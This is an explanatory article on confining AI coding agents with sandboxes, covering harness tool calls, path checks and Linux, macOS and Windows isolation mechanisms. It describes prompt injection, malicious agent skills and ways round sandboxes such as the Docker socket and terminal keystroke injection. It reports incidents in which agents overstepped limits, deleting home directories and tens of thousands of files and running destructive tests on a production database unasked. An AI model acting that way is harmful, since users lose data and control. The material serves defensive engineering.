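# Sandboxing AI agents that handle untrusted code and files

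## What an AI agent can reach on a computer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often run these tools on a developer's own machine, which also holds the developer's documents, passwords and source code. Much of what they handle there is untrusted input, meaning code, files or text whose author the user has no reason to trust, such as a downloaded package or a repository that somebody linked to. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the agent's processes can read, change and contact, using controls that the confined code cannot alter. Without a sandbox, an agent on an ordinary computer can reach nearly everything its user can.

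### From a request to a running process

A model acts on a computer only through another program. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the model outputs a structured request, containing a tool's name and arguments, and an ordinary program carries it out and sends back the result. That program is the harness. Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers. Shell commands and file edits run wherever the harness runs. For a local agent, that is the host, which is the computer a sandbox has to protect, along with its user's files and accounts.

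*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one such exchange. The user asks the model to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model responds by calling a tool named `shell`. The call specifies the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the folder in which to run it. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call.

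When the harness starts `cat`, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory, an identifying number and a record of the user account it belongs to. The harness is also a process, and `cat` is its child. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, the numbers the system uses to decide what a process may do. So if Ana starts an agent from her terminal, the agent and `cat` both run as Ana, and so, normally, does a script that a package installer launches three levels further down the process tree. Windows achieves the same result with access tokens. Every process that runs on a user's behalf carries a copy of a token that lists the account's identity, groups and privileges, according to Microsoft's *Access tokens*.

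On its own, a process can do little except compute in its own memory. To open a file, start another program or connect to another machine, it makes a system call, which is a request that the kernel, the core of the operating system, carries out or refuses. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page calls the system call "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". For files, the kernel checks the permission bits. Each file has separate read, write and execute bits for its owner, members of its group and everybody else. If the relevant bit is not set, the call fails with "Permission denied".

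If only Ana may read her private login key, the file's permission bits keep out every other ordinary account on the machine. Her agent can still read the key because its processes carry her user ID, and the check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model chose the command. The same IDs determine which other running programs the agent's processes may stop. An agent started as root, the administrator account, bypasses the file permission checks altogether.

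System calls identify files by path. An absolute path, such as `/home/ana/project/README.md`, begins with a slash and is followed from the top of the file tree. A relative path, such as `README.md`, is followed from the working directory. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page, a process inherits its working directory from its parent and can change it with a system call. Two dots stand for the folder above, so from `/home/ana/project`, the path `../letters` leads to `/home/ana/letters`. The working directory neither grants nor removes access rights, and the workspace that a product assigns to its agent may be nothing more than a working directory.

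Products differ in whether they confine agents by default. According to its *Tool Permissions* documentation, the AI assistant Jan runs its command-line agent unconfined by default, with the same trust as any other tool the user starts from a terminal. Codex applies a sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's professional network and university forums, and Prasakis treats the figure as anecdotal, but it is consistent with agents usually running unconfined.

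### File tools and the command shell

Some of an agent's actions don't go through a shell. Most harnesses also have built-in file tools, with names like Read, Edit, Write and Grep. When the model calls Read, the harness typically opens the file itself without starting a child process. When Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to log everything an agent did for *Overeager Coding Agents*, their shell recorder missed the built-in tools, so they had to add a second recorder that read the harness's event stream.

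A limit on shell commands has the same gap, because it doesn't cover the agent's other tools. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the operating system confines shell commands and their child processes, while a separate permission system inside the harness controls Read, Edit and Write. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex likewise covers only Codex's built-in shell tool, and tools from outside providers need their own guardrails. Conversely, if a harness blocks Read from opening a file but doesn't restrict the shell, the agent can still print the file with `cat`.

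### Hostile code, hostile text and honest mistakes

Harm can start with the code that an agent runs. Installing a package may execute scripts that its author included, and building or testing an unfamiliar project runs whatever code it contains. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that a single task may invoke installers, test runners and generated snippets dozens of times a minute, and that agents routinely run code no human has reviewed. Harm can also come from add-ons for agents. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes programs that users install to extend an agent. In such a case the program causes the damage, even though the model may have done exactly what its user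 wanted.

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This can happen because, in the loop that Bolin describes, the harness puts the output of every tool into the same conversation as the user's request. The model therefore reads a line in a README addressed to AI assistants together with what the user typed. The attack needs no hostile program, since the commands that follow can be ordinary ones, such as reading a key and uploading a file. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-type agents, open-source assistants that users extend with skills, and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. They consider it infeasible, for the foreseeable future, to make models resist such manipulation. According to Wang and Zheng, the danger becomes acute when one context combines private data,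 untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A legitimate step of an agent's work often needs all three.

Agents also do damage when no attacker is involved. In a case from September 2026, an agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes how the agent mistook the junctions for real folders, followed them into the developer's live files and deleted about 48,000 files. The deletion took just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'I broke something'*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that another agent mistook its user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

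Qu and colleagues measured this kind of overreach in about 7,500 runs of 500 harmless scenarios. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents they compared deleted the passwords. Across all scenarios, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, while OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the harness. Every scenario was designed to contain a trap, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

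*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used routine programming tasks instead. Unrequested deletions hardly occurred when the task was to write code, but when it was to move, add or remove files, two open-source agents deleted something they should have kept in 8% to 24% of runs, depending on the model. The models tested, including GPT-5, have since had several successors, and the percentages would probably differ for current models. Agents make other mistakes too, and *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, lists among its typical unintended outcomes corrupted input data and files that every account on the machine can write to.

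### Why the cause does not matter to a sandbox

A request to delete a file in Ana's home directory reaches the kernel as one system call with one path, whether it came from a malicious installer, a model influenced by a web page, or a model that misread a folder name. A rule that makes this path unwritable stops all three. Prasakis therefore treats the agent itself as the adversary and calls the reason it turns hostile "immaterial to the threat model". OpenAI makes a similar point in its Codex documentation, where the user's trust rests on enforced limits rather than on the agent's intentions alone. A filter that looks for injected instructions is less general, since it would have found nothing suspicious in the case of the junctions.

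A rule that doesn't depend on an action's cause doesn't depend on its purpose either, so it permits any harm that stays inside the limits. The password file in the tidying scenario was in the folder the agent had to clean, so a sandbox with that folder writable would have allowed the deletion. But a sandbox could have protected the 48,000 files if they were outside the writable area and it checked where a junction actually led.

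### Four questions that define a sandbox

A sandbox limits what the confined processes can read, change and contact, and sandboxes differ in those limits and in what enforces them. The table compares an ordinary process with a shell command in Claude Code's sandbox, using the defaults that Anthropic documented in May 2026.

| Question | Ordinary process | Shell command in Claude Code's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
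| What can it read? | Whatever the user can read | The same, except for certain denied folders |
| What can it change? | Whatever the user can change | The working directory and its subfolders |
| What can it contact? | Any address the computer can reach | Domains that the user has approved |
| Who enforces the answer? | The kernel, according to the user account | Additional operating-system rules for files, and a proxy server outside the sandbox for the network |

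The strength of a limit on an agent depends on where it is enforced. Codex includes a description of its sandbox in the text it sends to the model, which helps the model plan but does not confine the agent. Pirch and colleagues observe that security advice in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, and that later text can override it. A check inside the harness is firmer, but it covers only the requests that pass through the harness. A script that the shell has already started makes its system calls directly, so its limits must be enforced in the kernel or another layer that the script cannot rewrite. Approval prompts have a different role from the sandbox. The documentation for the code editor Zed describes permissions as restricting whether a tool action may run, and the sandbox as restricting what the action can do once it is running.

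Operating systems restricted what programs could reach long before AI agents existed. When time-sharing systems let several people's programs run on one computer, operating systems separated them into processes with their own memory. The principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires, later shaped Unix tools such as `sudo` and the app permissions on phones. Pirch and colleagues argue for treating the language model the way operating systems have long treated a user, as someone whom others may trick and whose mistakes the system must withstand.

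A sandbox has two boundaries, and securing one does not secure the other. Prasakis calls the boundary between the sandbox and the host "south". It keeps the agent from installing malware on the host or deleting the user's files. The "north" boundary, between the sandbox and the rest of the world, keeps the data inside from leaving and the agent from attacking other machines. Suppose Ana gives an agent a separate virtual machine, copies a confidential project into it and leaves the internet connection open. The files on her own computer are well protected, but one injected instruction could be enough to send the project out over the internet.

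File limits and network limits also depend on each other. Claude Code's defaults let a shell command read most of the computer, including login keys, so the network rules must stop it from sending those keys out. If the file rules fail, a compromised agent could tamper with system resources to gain network access. Anthropic therefore says effective sandboxing needs both.

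## Why a default working directory does not confine an agent

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's computer, gives each agent a workspace, the folder that holds the agent's instructions and notes. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that this folder is the "default cwd, not a hard sandbox" (cwd means current working directory). File tools resolve relative paths from the workspace, but an absolute path can still reach the rest of the host unless the user has turned on sandboxing.

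Many users expect an agent to stay inside its project folder. One user, whose agent had deleted files outside the project folder, wrote in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, that users "reasonably expect a development tool to operate strictly within the specified project directory".

### How a path leaves the workspace

Docker's *Filesystem Tool* documents a set of file tools for agents. The tools accept relative paths, absolute paths, and paths that begin with `~`, which they expand to the user's home directory. By default they are unrestricted, so an agent can use absolute paths or `..` to reach anything its process can access.

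Suppose Ana's agent starts in `/home/ana/project`. It can refer to a letter outside that directory as `../letters/draft.txt` or `/home/ana/letters/draft.txt`, or in a shell command as `~/letters/draft.txt` or `$HOME/letters/draft.txt`. HOME is an environment variable, a named value that each process passes to its children, and it normally holds the path of the home directory. The shell replaces `~` and `$HOME` with that path before it starts the program. Only the `..` path depends on the working directory, and the kernel applies the same permission check to all four.

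OpenClaw's default workspace is `~/.openclaw/workspace`, and OpenClaw stores its configuration, credentials and session records in the parent folder, `~/.openclaw`. The relative path `..` therefore leads from the folder with the agent's notes to the one with the credentials.

Programs that the agent starts can also reach files outside the working directory. Many use absolute paths, such as installers that save settings in the home directory. These paths may never appear in the model's input or output, since they are inside the program. Even a simple edit can start a program. For example, Docker's tools can run a command such as a code formatter each time the agent changes a file, and that command runs with the same user's permissions.

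A model can also misread a path. One agent deleted its user's profile folder instead of a misplaced backup. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was apparently using a Unix-style shell on Windows, which writes `C:\Users\` as `/c/Users/`, and the agent seems to have mistaken the unfamiliar form for a temporary copy. Its delete command contained an absolute path, so the working directory made no difference.

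### Path checks in the file tools

In some products, when the model calls a tool to write a file, the harness works out which file the path refers to and blocks the write if that file is outside the workspace. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes two such settings. One is on by default and keeps the `apply_patch` tool from writing or deleting outside the workspace, even with sandboxing off. The other, `tools.fs.workspaceOnly`, is optional and applies the same limit to the read, write and edit tools and to images that the harness loads automatically.

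Docker's tools use lists of allowed and forbidden folders, and the forbidden list takes precedence. A user could allow their home directory but forbid the subfolder that holds their login keys. If the model requests a forbidden path, the tool returns an error without accessing the disk, and the model can adjust its plan.

Such checks stop a model that gets a path wrong or follows an injected instruction to overwrite a file with the write tool. But neither OpenClaw setting covers `exec`, the tool that runs shell commands, so if the write tool returns an error, the model can still change the file through the shell. It may do this without any bad intent, since trying another tool is a natural response to an error.

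A harness can also check shell commands. ZeroClaw, another agent, blocks paths outside the workspace both in its file tools and in shell commands that touch files. But a command's text may not contain the paths the program will use. The command `python3 tidy.py` names one file in the project, but the script may open thousands of others and compute their paths only as it runs, so checking the command's text cannot, in general, determine which files will be opened. ZeroClaw also has a separate operating-system sandbox, which stays on in the agent's most permissive mode, when the workspace rule is off.

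Each tool also has to apply the check, and developers can forget to add it to one. OSV's *CVE-2026-35658* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how OpenClaw's image tool ignored the workspace-only setting before version 2026.3.2 and could read files that the other file tools would have rejected. OSV's *GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc* describes the same omission in the code that loads images mentioned in a prompt. That flaw mattered only when sandboxing was on and the sandbox contained a mounted folder outside the workspace. The harness's check failed, but the container still limited what the image loader could read. OpenClaw's developers have fixed both flaws, but any new tool that opens files with its own code could reintroduce the problem.

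### Links, and changes after the check

The simplest check tests whether the requested path begins with `/home/ana/project`. This accepts `/home/ana/project/../letters`, which leads to a sibling folder, and `/home/ana/project-old`, a different folder with a similar name. A better check resolves any `..` parts first, then compares whole folder names. OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* describes a library called fs-safe that rejects such escapes and avoids comparing the beginnings of paths.

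Symbolic links are harder to handle. A symbolic link is a file that holds the path of another file or folder, and the kernel normally follows that path when a program opens the link. If the project contains a link called `notes` that points to `/home/ana/letters`, then `/home/ana/project/notes/draft.txt` looks like a project file but is one of Ana's letters. Git repositories can include symbolic links, so a stranger who wrote the project may have chosen where the link points.

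The Windows junctions in the September 2026 deletion work in a similar way. SC Media UK reports that the agent also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer could not recover the file history. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the story comes from a single Reddit post, since deleted, so the details are uncertain. The mechanism is ordinary, though, and any program that deletes folders recursively has to avoid following links.

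A harness has to resolve symbolic links before it compares paths, as Docker's tools do. When a user has set up an allowed or forbidden list, Docker's tools also reject links whose target doesn't exist, because writing through such a link could create a new file outside the allowed folders. Hard links need a different check because a hard link is a second name for the same file, with no target path to resolve. A file in the workspace may therefore also have a name outside it. The fs-safe library can refuse hard links in operations that call for it.

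Even a correct path check can be out of date by the time the harness opens the file, because another process may have replaced a folder on that path with a link. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It is a realistic worry with agents because a script the agent started earlier may still be running under the same user account and in the same folders.

The remedy is to have the kernel look up the file and enforce the boundary in one operation. The program opens the permitted folder once and keeps a handle to it. It then requests each file relative to that handle, and the lookup fails if `..` or a link would lead outside the folder. Docker's tools work this way when the user has set an allowed list. OpenClaw's library has an optional helper process that uses folder handles for changes such as renaming and deleting, which narrows the gap but may not close it. OpenClaw leaves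 the helper off by default, partly because many installations don't need it. Users who need it can choose `require`, which makes operations fail if the helper can't start, or `auto`, which lets operations continue without it.

OpenClaw says that the library "is not a sandbox". It protects trusted OpenClaw code from path names that may come from an untrusted source. It does not restrict programs that never call it, such as a script in a downloaded repository.

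### Five operations under three designs

In the table, an agent starts in `/home/ana/project` and runs as Ana, whose account has permission to change all the files involved. In the right-hand column, the kernel lets the agent's processes, including the one that runs the file tools, write only inside the project.

| Operation | Working directory only | Path checks in the file tools | Writes limited by the kernel |
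|---|---|---|---|
| Write `README.md` in the project | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Write `../letters/draft.txt` in a sibling folder | Succeeds | File tool refuses, shell command succeeds | Fails |
| Edit `~/.bashrc`, a shell startup file | Succeeds | File tool refuses, shell command succeeds | Fails |
| Write to `notes/draft.txt`, where `notes` is a link to `/home/ana/letters` | Succeeds | File tool refuses if it resolves the link, shell command succeeds | Fails, because the file at the end of the link is outside the project |
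| Run a script that deletes files in `/home/ana/photos` | Script deletes the files | Script deletes the files | Script runs, but its deletions fail |

The startup file needs particular care because Ana's shell runs the commands in it whenever she opens a terminal. A line that an agent adds there can run later, outside the agent's session and with all of Ana's permissions.

A product can match more than one column. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not everything else in a session. Claude Code therefore matches the right-hand column for shell commands and the middle column for file edits. This is much safer than path checks alone, because the harness carries out the file edits itself and can block them.

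Even in the right-hand column, the agent can still read Ana's letters and delete anything in the project.

### What changes when OpenClaw's sandbox is on

OpenClaw can run its tools in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system. According to its sandboxing overview, the tools that run inside include the shell and the read, write, edit and `apply_patch` tools. Because the same container restricts the shell and the file tools, the model can't get around a refusal by switching from one to the other. The Gateway, OpenClaw's central process, stays on the host.

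Sandboxing is off by default. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* gives three modes:

- `off` runs tools on the host, except in sessions where the creator's role requires a sandbox.
- `non-main` sandboxes every session except the agent's main one. Group chats and channels always count as non-main.
- `all` sandboxes every session.

The `non-main` mode suits an assistant whose main risk is messages from other people. It gives no protection when the user asks the agent to examine a downloaded project in the main session, because that session's tools still run on the host. The `all` mode is safer for such work. An administrator can also require a sandbox for particular user roles. If the container software is then unavailable, the session fails instead of falling back to the host.

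A separate setting determines how many containers there are. By default, each agent uses one container for all its sandboxed sessions. With `session`, each session has its own container, and with `shared`, all sandboxed sessions use the same one. The `session` setting is preferable for unknown files, since a program that one task leaves behind in a shared container could interfere with the next task.

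The user also decides how much of the agent's real workspace is visible inside. The table summarizes the options in OpenClaw's *Workspace access*.

| Setting | What the tools see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| `none` (default) | A separate workspace under `~/.openclaw/sandboxes` | That separate workspace |
| `ro` | The agent's workspace, read-only, at `/agent` | Not the agent's workspace; the write, edit and `apply_patch` tools are off |
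| `rw` | The agent's workspace at `/workspace` | The agent's workspace |

If Ana makes her project the agent's workspace and chooses `rw`, the agent can still change the real `README.md` on her computer. The other four operations no longer reach her files. The container doesn't include her letters, photos or startup file unless she adds them. Inside it, `~` is the container user's home directory, and a link to `/home/ana/letters` is broken. With `none`, the agent can't reach even the real `README.md`. With `ro`, the agent can read the project, but shell commands can't change it because the mount itself is read-only.

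OpenClaw's *Docker backend* describes a container that, by default, has no network access and has read-only system folders. By default, OpenClaw also removes all Linux capabilities (the separate powers that make up the administrator's rights) and sets the `no-new-privileges` option, which prevents a program from gaining extra rights by starting another one.

These defaults interfere with some ordinary tasks. Installing packages fails because an installer typically needs network access, writable system folders and the administrator account inside the container. A user can relax all three restrictions, but it's usually better to build the required software into the container image beforehand so that the agent's session can stay restricted.

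Users can also create openings on purpose. A bind mount makes an extra host folder visible in the container, and if it is writable, the agent can change the real files there. OpenClaw blocks some dangerous mounts by default, including `/etc`, common credential folders and the socket that controls Docker, and it resolves links in a path before checking it. The `tools.elevated` setting lets approved senders run shell commands outside the sandbox. OpenClaw calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" but says it materially limits the damage from a model's mistakes.

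### The home-directory deletions of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, an agent deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI investor and founder, before he stopped it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) summarizes Shumer's account. He had given the agent a cleanup task, and it was running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released the day before, in a high-autonomy mode of Codex. A sub-agent assigned to review work expanded `$HOME` incorrectly and ran a recursive delete on the whole home directory.

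OpenAI confirmed that there were other such cases. Willison (2026) quotes a July 16 statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team and had investigated "a handful of reports". According to Sottiaux, the deletions were most common in full access mode, without the sandbox and without auto review, a feature that checks for high-risk actions and rejects them. The model tried to point HOME to a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This can happen when the model changes HOME in one shell and cleans up in another. The second shell still has the original value, so a command meant for the temporary directory deletes the user's files.

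Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux said such deletions happened "extremely rarely" and that OpenAI did not want this behavior even in full access mode. OpenAI planned to steer more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. OpenAI had patched the problem by August 20, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

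The developer Daniel Vaughan makes a stronger claim in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), writing that none of the reported deletions occurred behind Codex's sandbox or in the modes that require approval. OpenAI's "most commonly" leaves room for exceptions. The reports also can't show how often the sandbox blocked a deletion, because users whose files survive have little reason to post about it. Still, both accounts are consistent with the table of five operations.

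Similar accidents had happened with other models. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac while cleaning up an old repository. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation that the delete command listed three project folders and then, by accident, `~/`. Docker's blog post about this case also describes a November 2025 incident in which an agent had created a folder literally named `~`. When the agent tried to remove it, the shell expanded the name to the home directory. In October 2025, an agent started deleting from the top of the file tree. File permissions protected the system's folders, as thousands of "Permission denied" messages showed, but the user's own files were lost. Docker sells a sandbox for agents, so it has an interest in such stories, and we can't tell from them how common the problem is. But the shell behaviour behind them is standard and easy to reproduce.

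If Shumer's agent had been able to write only to the project and a temporary folder, the kernel would have blocked the same command from deleting the documents, photos and keys elsewhere in the home directory. The command could still have destroyed the project, if the project was inside the home directory, because the agent needed write access to it. In a container or virtual machine that held only the project, the other files would not have been there to delete.

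A few days later, a developer named Bruno Lemos lost a production database. Vaughan reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. File limits might not have helped, because a production database usually runs on another machine, where the host's file rules don't apply. If this one did, preventing the loss would have required blocking the agent's connection to the database or withholding the password.

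## How the operating system limits which files a process can change

A harness with a sandbox gives the operating system a file policy before starting a command. The policy defines what the command may read and change, and the kernel applies it to the command and every process the command starts. Linux, macOS and Windows use different mechanisms, which produce different errors and leave different gaps in enforcement, but the policies themselves look similar.

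### A file policy and the rule that decides a request

A file policy can be written as three sets of paths: readable, writable and denied. Each entry covers the file or folder it names and everything beneath it. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives the rule that Codex uses when several entries cover the same file. With a default added for files that no entry covers, the whole procedure is:

1. Of all the entries that cover the requested path, take the most specific one.
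2. If that entry is writable, the process may read and change the file. If it is readable, the process may only read it. If it is denied, the process may do neither.
3. If the same path is in more than one set, denied beats writable, and writable beats readable.
4. If no entry covers the path, refuse.

If a policy denies access to `~/Documents` but makes `~/Documents/codex` writable, a command can use the `codex` folder and nothing else in Documents. The ordinary permission checks still apply, so no policy can give an agent access to a file that the user running it can't open.

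The same lists of allowed and denied paths give different results in different tools. Claude Code also gives the narrower path precedence when rules about reading overlap. But for writing, Anthropic says its sandbox runtime gives denied paths precedence over allowed ones, so a user can't deny a folder and then allow writing to one of its subfolders. Landlock, a Linux mechanism described below, has no list of denied paths. Anyone who moves a policy from one tool to another should test a few paths on either side of each boundary.

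Suppose Ana's agent has to build a C program. The build needs the project, a temporary folder, the system's libraries and `/dev/null`, a special file that discards whatever a program writes to it. A suitable policy is:

- **Readable:** `/usr`, `/lib`, `/home/ana/project/.git`
- **Writable:** `/home/ana/project`, `/tmp/build`, `/dev/null`
- **Denied:** `/home/ana/project/.env`, which holds passwords

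| Request from the build | Deciding entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/usr/include/stdio.h` | `/usr`, readable | Allowed |
| Write `/tmp/build/main.o` | `/tmp/build`, writable | Allowed |
| Write `/home/ana/project/app` | `/home/ana/project`, writable | Allowed |
| Change `/home/ana/project/.git/config` | `/home/ana/project/.git`, readable | Refused |
| Read `/home/ana/project/.env` | `/home/ana/project/.env`, denied | Refused |
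| Save a download in `/home/ana/.cache` | None | Refused |

The last refusal would break many real builds, because package managers keep caches in the home directory. Ana could make the cache writable, but her own builds would then use files that the agent's build had put there. Pointing the package manager at a cache inside `/tmp/build` is safer. Policies usually need a little tuning like this. Wang and Zheng ran `make`, `node`, `python3` and `pytest` unmodified in their sandbox after granting each tool access to its temporary folders.

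### Linux: a private view of the file system

On Linux, Codex and Claude Code both rely on bubblewrap, a small program whose command is `bwrap`. It uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of some system resource. In a mount namespace, that resource is the list of mounts, which determines the folders a process can see. Arch Linux's *bwrap*, a copy of the program's manual, describes how it works. For Ana's build, the steps would be:

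1. `bwrap` creates a new mount namespace whose file system is completely empty and held in memory.
2. It mounts `/usr` and `/lib` from the host, read-only.
3. It mounts the project and `/tmp/build`, writable, and adds `/dev/null`.
4. It mounts `.git` again, read-only, on top of the writable project, and puts an empty file over `.env`.
5. It starts the build.

`bwrap` applies mounts in the order it receives them. If the project directory were mounted after `.git`, its writable mount would cover the read-only one, and the process could change `.git`.

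When the build opens a file, the kernel follows the path through the build's own mounts. Ana's letters are not mounted, so trying to open them fails with "No such file or directory". Trying to change `.git/config` fails with "Read-only file system". Claude Code's users see the second error more often, because most of the computer is visible to its commands but not writable. Anthropic warns that `git checkout` can fail this way when it has to replace a protected file.

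Child processes start in the same namespace, so they see the same files. A process needs administrator powers to change the mounts, and by default `bwrap` leaves it none. But an ordinary user can create a user namespace and have administrator powers inside it, which is how `bwrap` can work without the administrator's password. A sandboxed program could try the same thing, so `bwrap` has an option that stops it from creating further user namespaces.

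Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces for everybody because these namespaces expose more of the kernel to ordinary programs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that a user on Ubuntu 24.04 may have to load an extra security profile before `bwrap` can start.

Mounts also don't restrict everything a process already has access to when it starts. A program that shares the user's terminal may be able to insert keystrokes into it, which the user's shell would then run outside the sandbox. Starting the program in a new terminal session or blocking the system call that inserts the keystrokes prevents this.

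### Linux: Landlock rules

Landlock leaves the process's view of the file system alone and adds a check to each request. It has been part of Linux since version 5.13, and a process needs no administrator rights to use it. Salaün's *Landlock* (2026), the kernel's own documentation, sets out the steps:

1. The launcher asks the kernel which version of Landlock it supports.
2. It creates a ruleset and lists the actions the ruleset will control, such as reading, writing and deleting files. The kernel will refuse every listed action unless a rule allows it.
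3. It adds rules, each of which allows certain actions in one folder and everything beneath it.
4. It sets `no_new_privs`, so that programs such as `sudo` can't give the process extra rights.
5. It applies the ruleset to itself and starts the command.

For each controlled action, the kernel looks for rules on the file and on the folders above it. If none allows the action, the process gets "Permission denied", the same message as for an ordinary permission failure. New child processes inherit the restrictions. A process can add another ruleset but cannot remove one.

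Each ruleset that a process applies becomes a layer. Within one layer, a single matching rule is enough to allow an action. Across layers, every layer has to allow it. Write U for the set of requests that ordinary permissions allow, and L₁, L₂ and so on for the sets that each layer allows. The process can then do

A₂ = U ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂

and a third layer gives A₃ = A₂ ∩ L₃. An intersection can't contain anything that was missing from A₂, so the third layer either removes access or changes nothing. Say the first layer lets Ana's build write to the project and `/tmp/build`. A hostile script in the build then applies a second layer that allows writing to `project/out` and to Ana's letters. Only `project/out` is in both layers, so the script has locked itself out of most of the project and gained nothing.

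Rights in Landlock depend on the folder a file is in, so the kernel refuses any move or hard link that would give a process more rights to the file. Otherwise, a script could move a read-only file into a writable folder and edit it there. Refused attempts fail with the error "Invalid cross-device link". The kernel also stops a confined process from using the debugging interface to control a process that has more access. A process can have at most 16 layers, and attempts to add more fail.

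Landlock handles exceptions badly because its rules can only grant access. A rule that makes the project writable also makes `.git` writable, and no narrower rule can make `.git` read-only again. A launcher can instead allow writes to each of the project's other subfolders separately, but then the build can't create new files at the top level of the project. Codex normally uses bubblewrap and falls back to Landlock on systems where bubblewrap doesn't work. OpenAI says Codex rejects any policy that mixes access levels in a way the Landlock fallback can't enforce.

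Landlock also can't yet restrict changes to a file's permission bits, owner or timestamps, so under Landlock alone a script could make Ana's private key readable to other accounts even if it can't open the key itself. A read-only mount prevents this. Files that were open before the ruleset took effect stay usable, so a launcher should close any that the command doesn't need. The first two versions of Landlock couldn't restrict truncation, so on an old kernel a process may be able to empty a file it isn't allowed to write to.

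### Linux: seccomp filters

Seccomp limits the system calls a process can make. Before starting the process, the launcher loads a short filter program into the kernel, which `bwrap` can do as part of its setup. The kernel then runs the filter on every system call the process makes. The filter receives the number that identifies the call and the raw values of its arguments. It can allow the call, make it fail with an error that the launcher chose (often "Operation not permitted"), or pass it to a supervising program for a decision. Child processes inherit the filter, as they do Landlock's rules.

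A seccomp filter can't enforce a file policy. When a process opens a file, the system call passes the path as a memory address, and the filter can't read the memory at that address. The filter can forbid mounting altogether, for instance, but it can't allow writing in one folder and forbid it in another.

Filtering helps a file sandbox by closing ways around its other rules. Claude Code, for example, has an optional filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. A sandboxed command that can reach Docker's socket can use Docker, which runs outside the sandbox with administrator rights, to change files. The mount rules would not prevent this because the command itself never touches the files.

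### macOS: Seatbelt profiles

Seatbelt is built into macOS, so users have nothing to install. The launcher writes a profile, a text that lists which operations to allow or deny and the paths they apply to. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex passes the profile to a system program called `sandbox-exec`, which starts the command under that profile. The kernel checks each file operation against the profile, and a refused operation fails with "Operation not permitted". Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* states that on both macOS and Linux the limits also cover any scripts and programs that the command starts.

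Profiles suit policies with exceptions, because one profile can make the project writable and still protect a folder inside it. They also make it easier to restrict files by name pattern. If a Codex user denies access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, Codex on Linux and Windows has to search for matching files before it starts the command, and the user may need to set how many folder levels the search covers. With a limit of three, a matching file five levels down would stay readable. OpenAI lists no such search for macOS.

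macOS has its own version of the Docker problem. Programs can send each other Apple Events, which are requests to open a file or perform some other action. If a sandboxed command could send them, it could launch other applications outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events by default, which also breaks some harmless commands, such as `open`.

### Windows: access lists and restricted tokens

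Windows has several isolation features, but none suited a coding agent. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why OpenAI rejected three of them. AppContainer, the native application sandbox, is for programs whose needs are known in advance, whereas an agent may run any developer tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine that is separate from the user's real project and unavailable in the Home edition. Integrity levels would have required marking the project as low-trust, which would have let every low-trust process on the computer write to it.

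OpenAI built its own sandbox from access lists and tokens. An access list is attached to a file or folder and states which identities may do what with it. A token, as the first section described, records the identities of a process. Codex's first design worked as follows:

1. A setup program invents an identity, called `sandbox-write`, that belongs to no real user.
2. It adds entries to the access lists on disk that let `sandbox-write` change the working directory and any other folders the user has chosen.
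3. It adds entries that deny `sandbox-write` the right to change `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` in the working directory.
4. Codex starts the command with a write-restricted token, which names `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in group.

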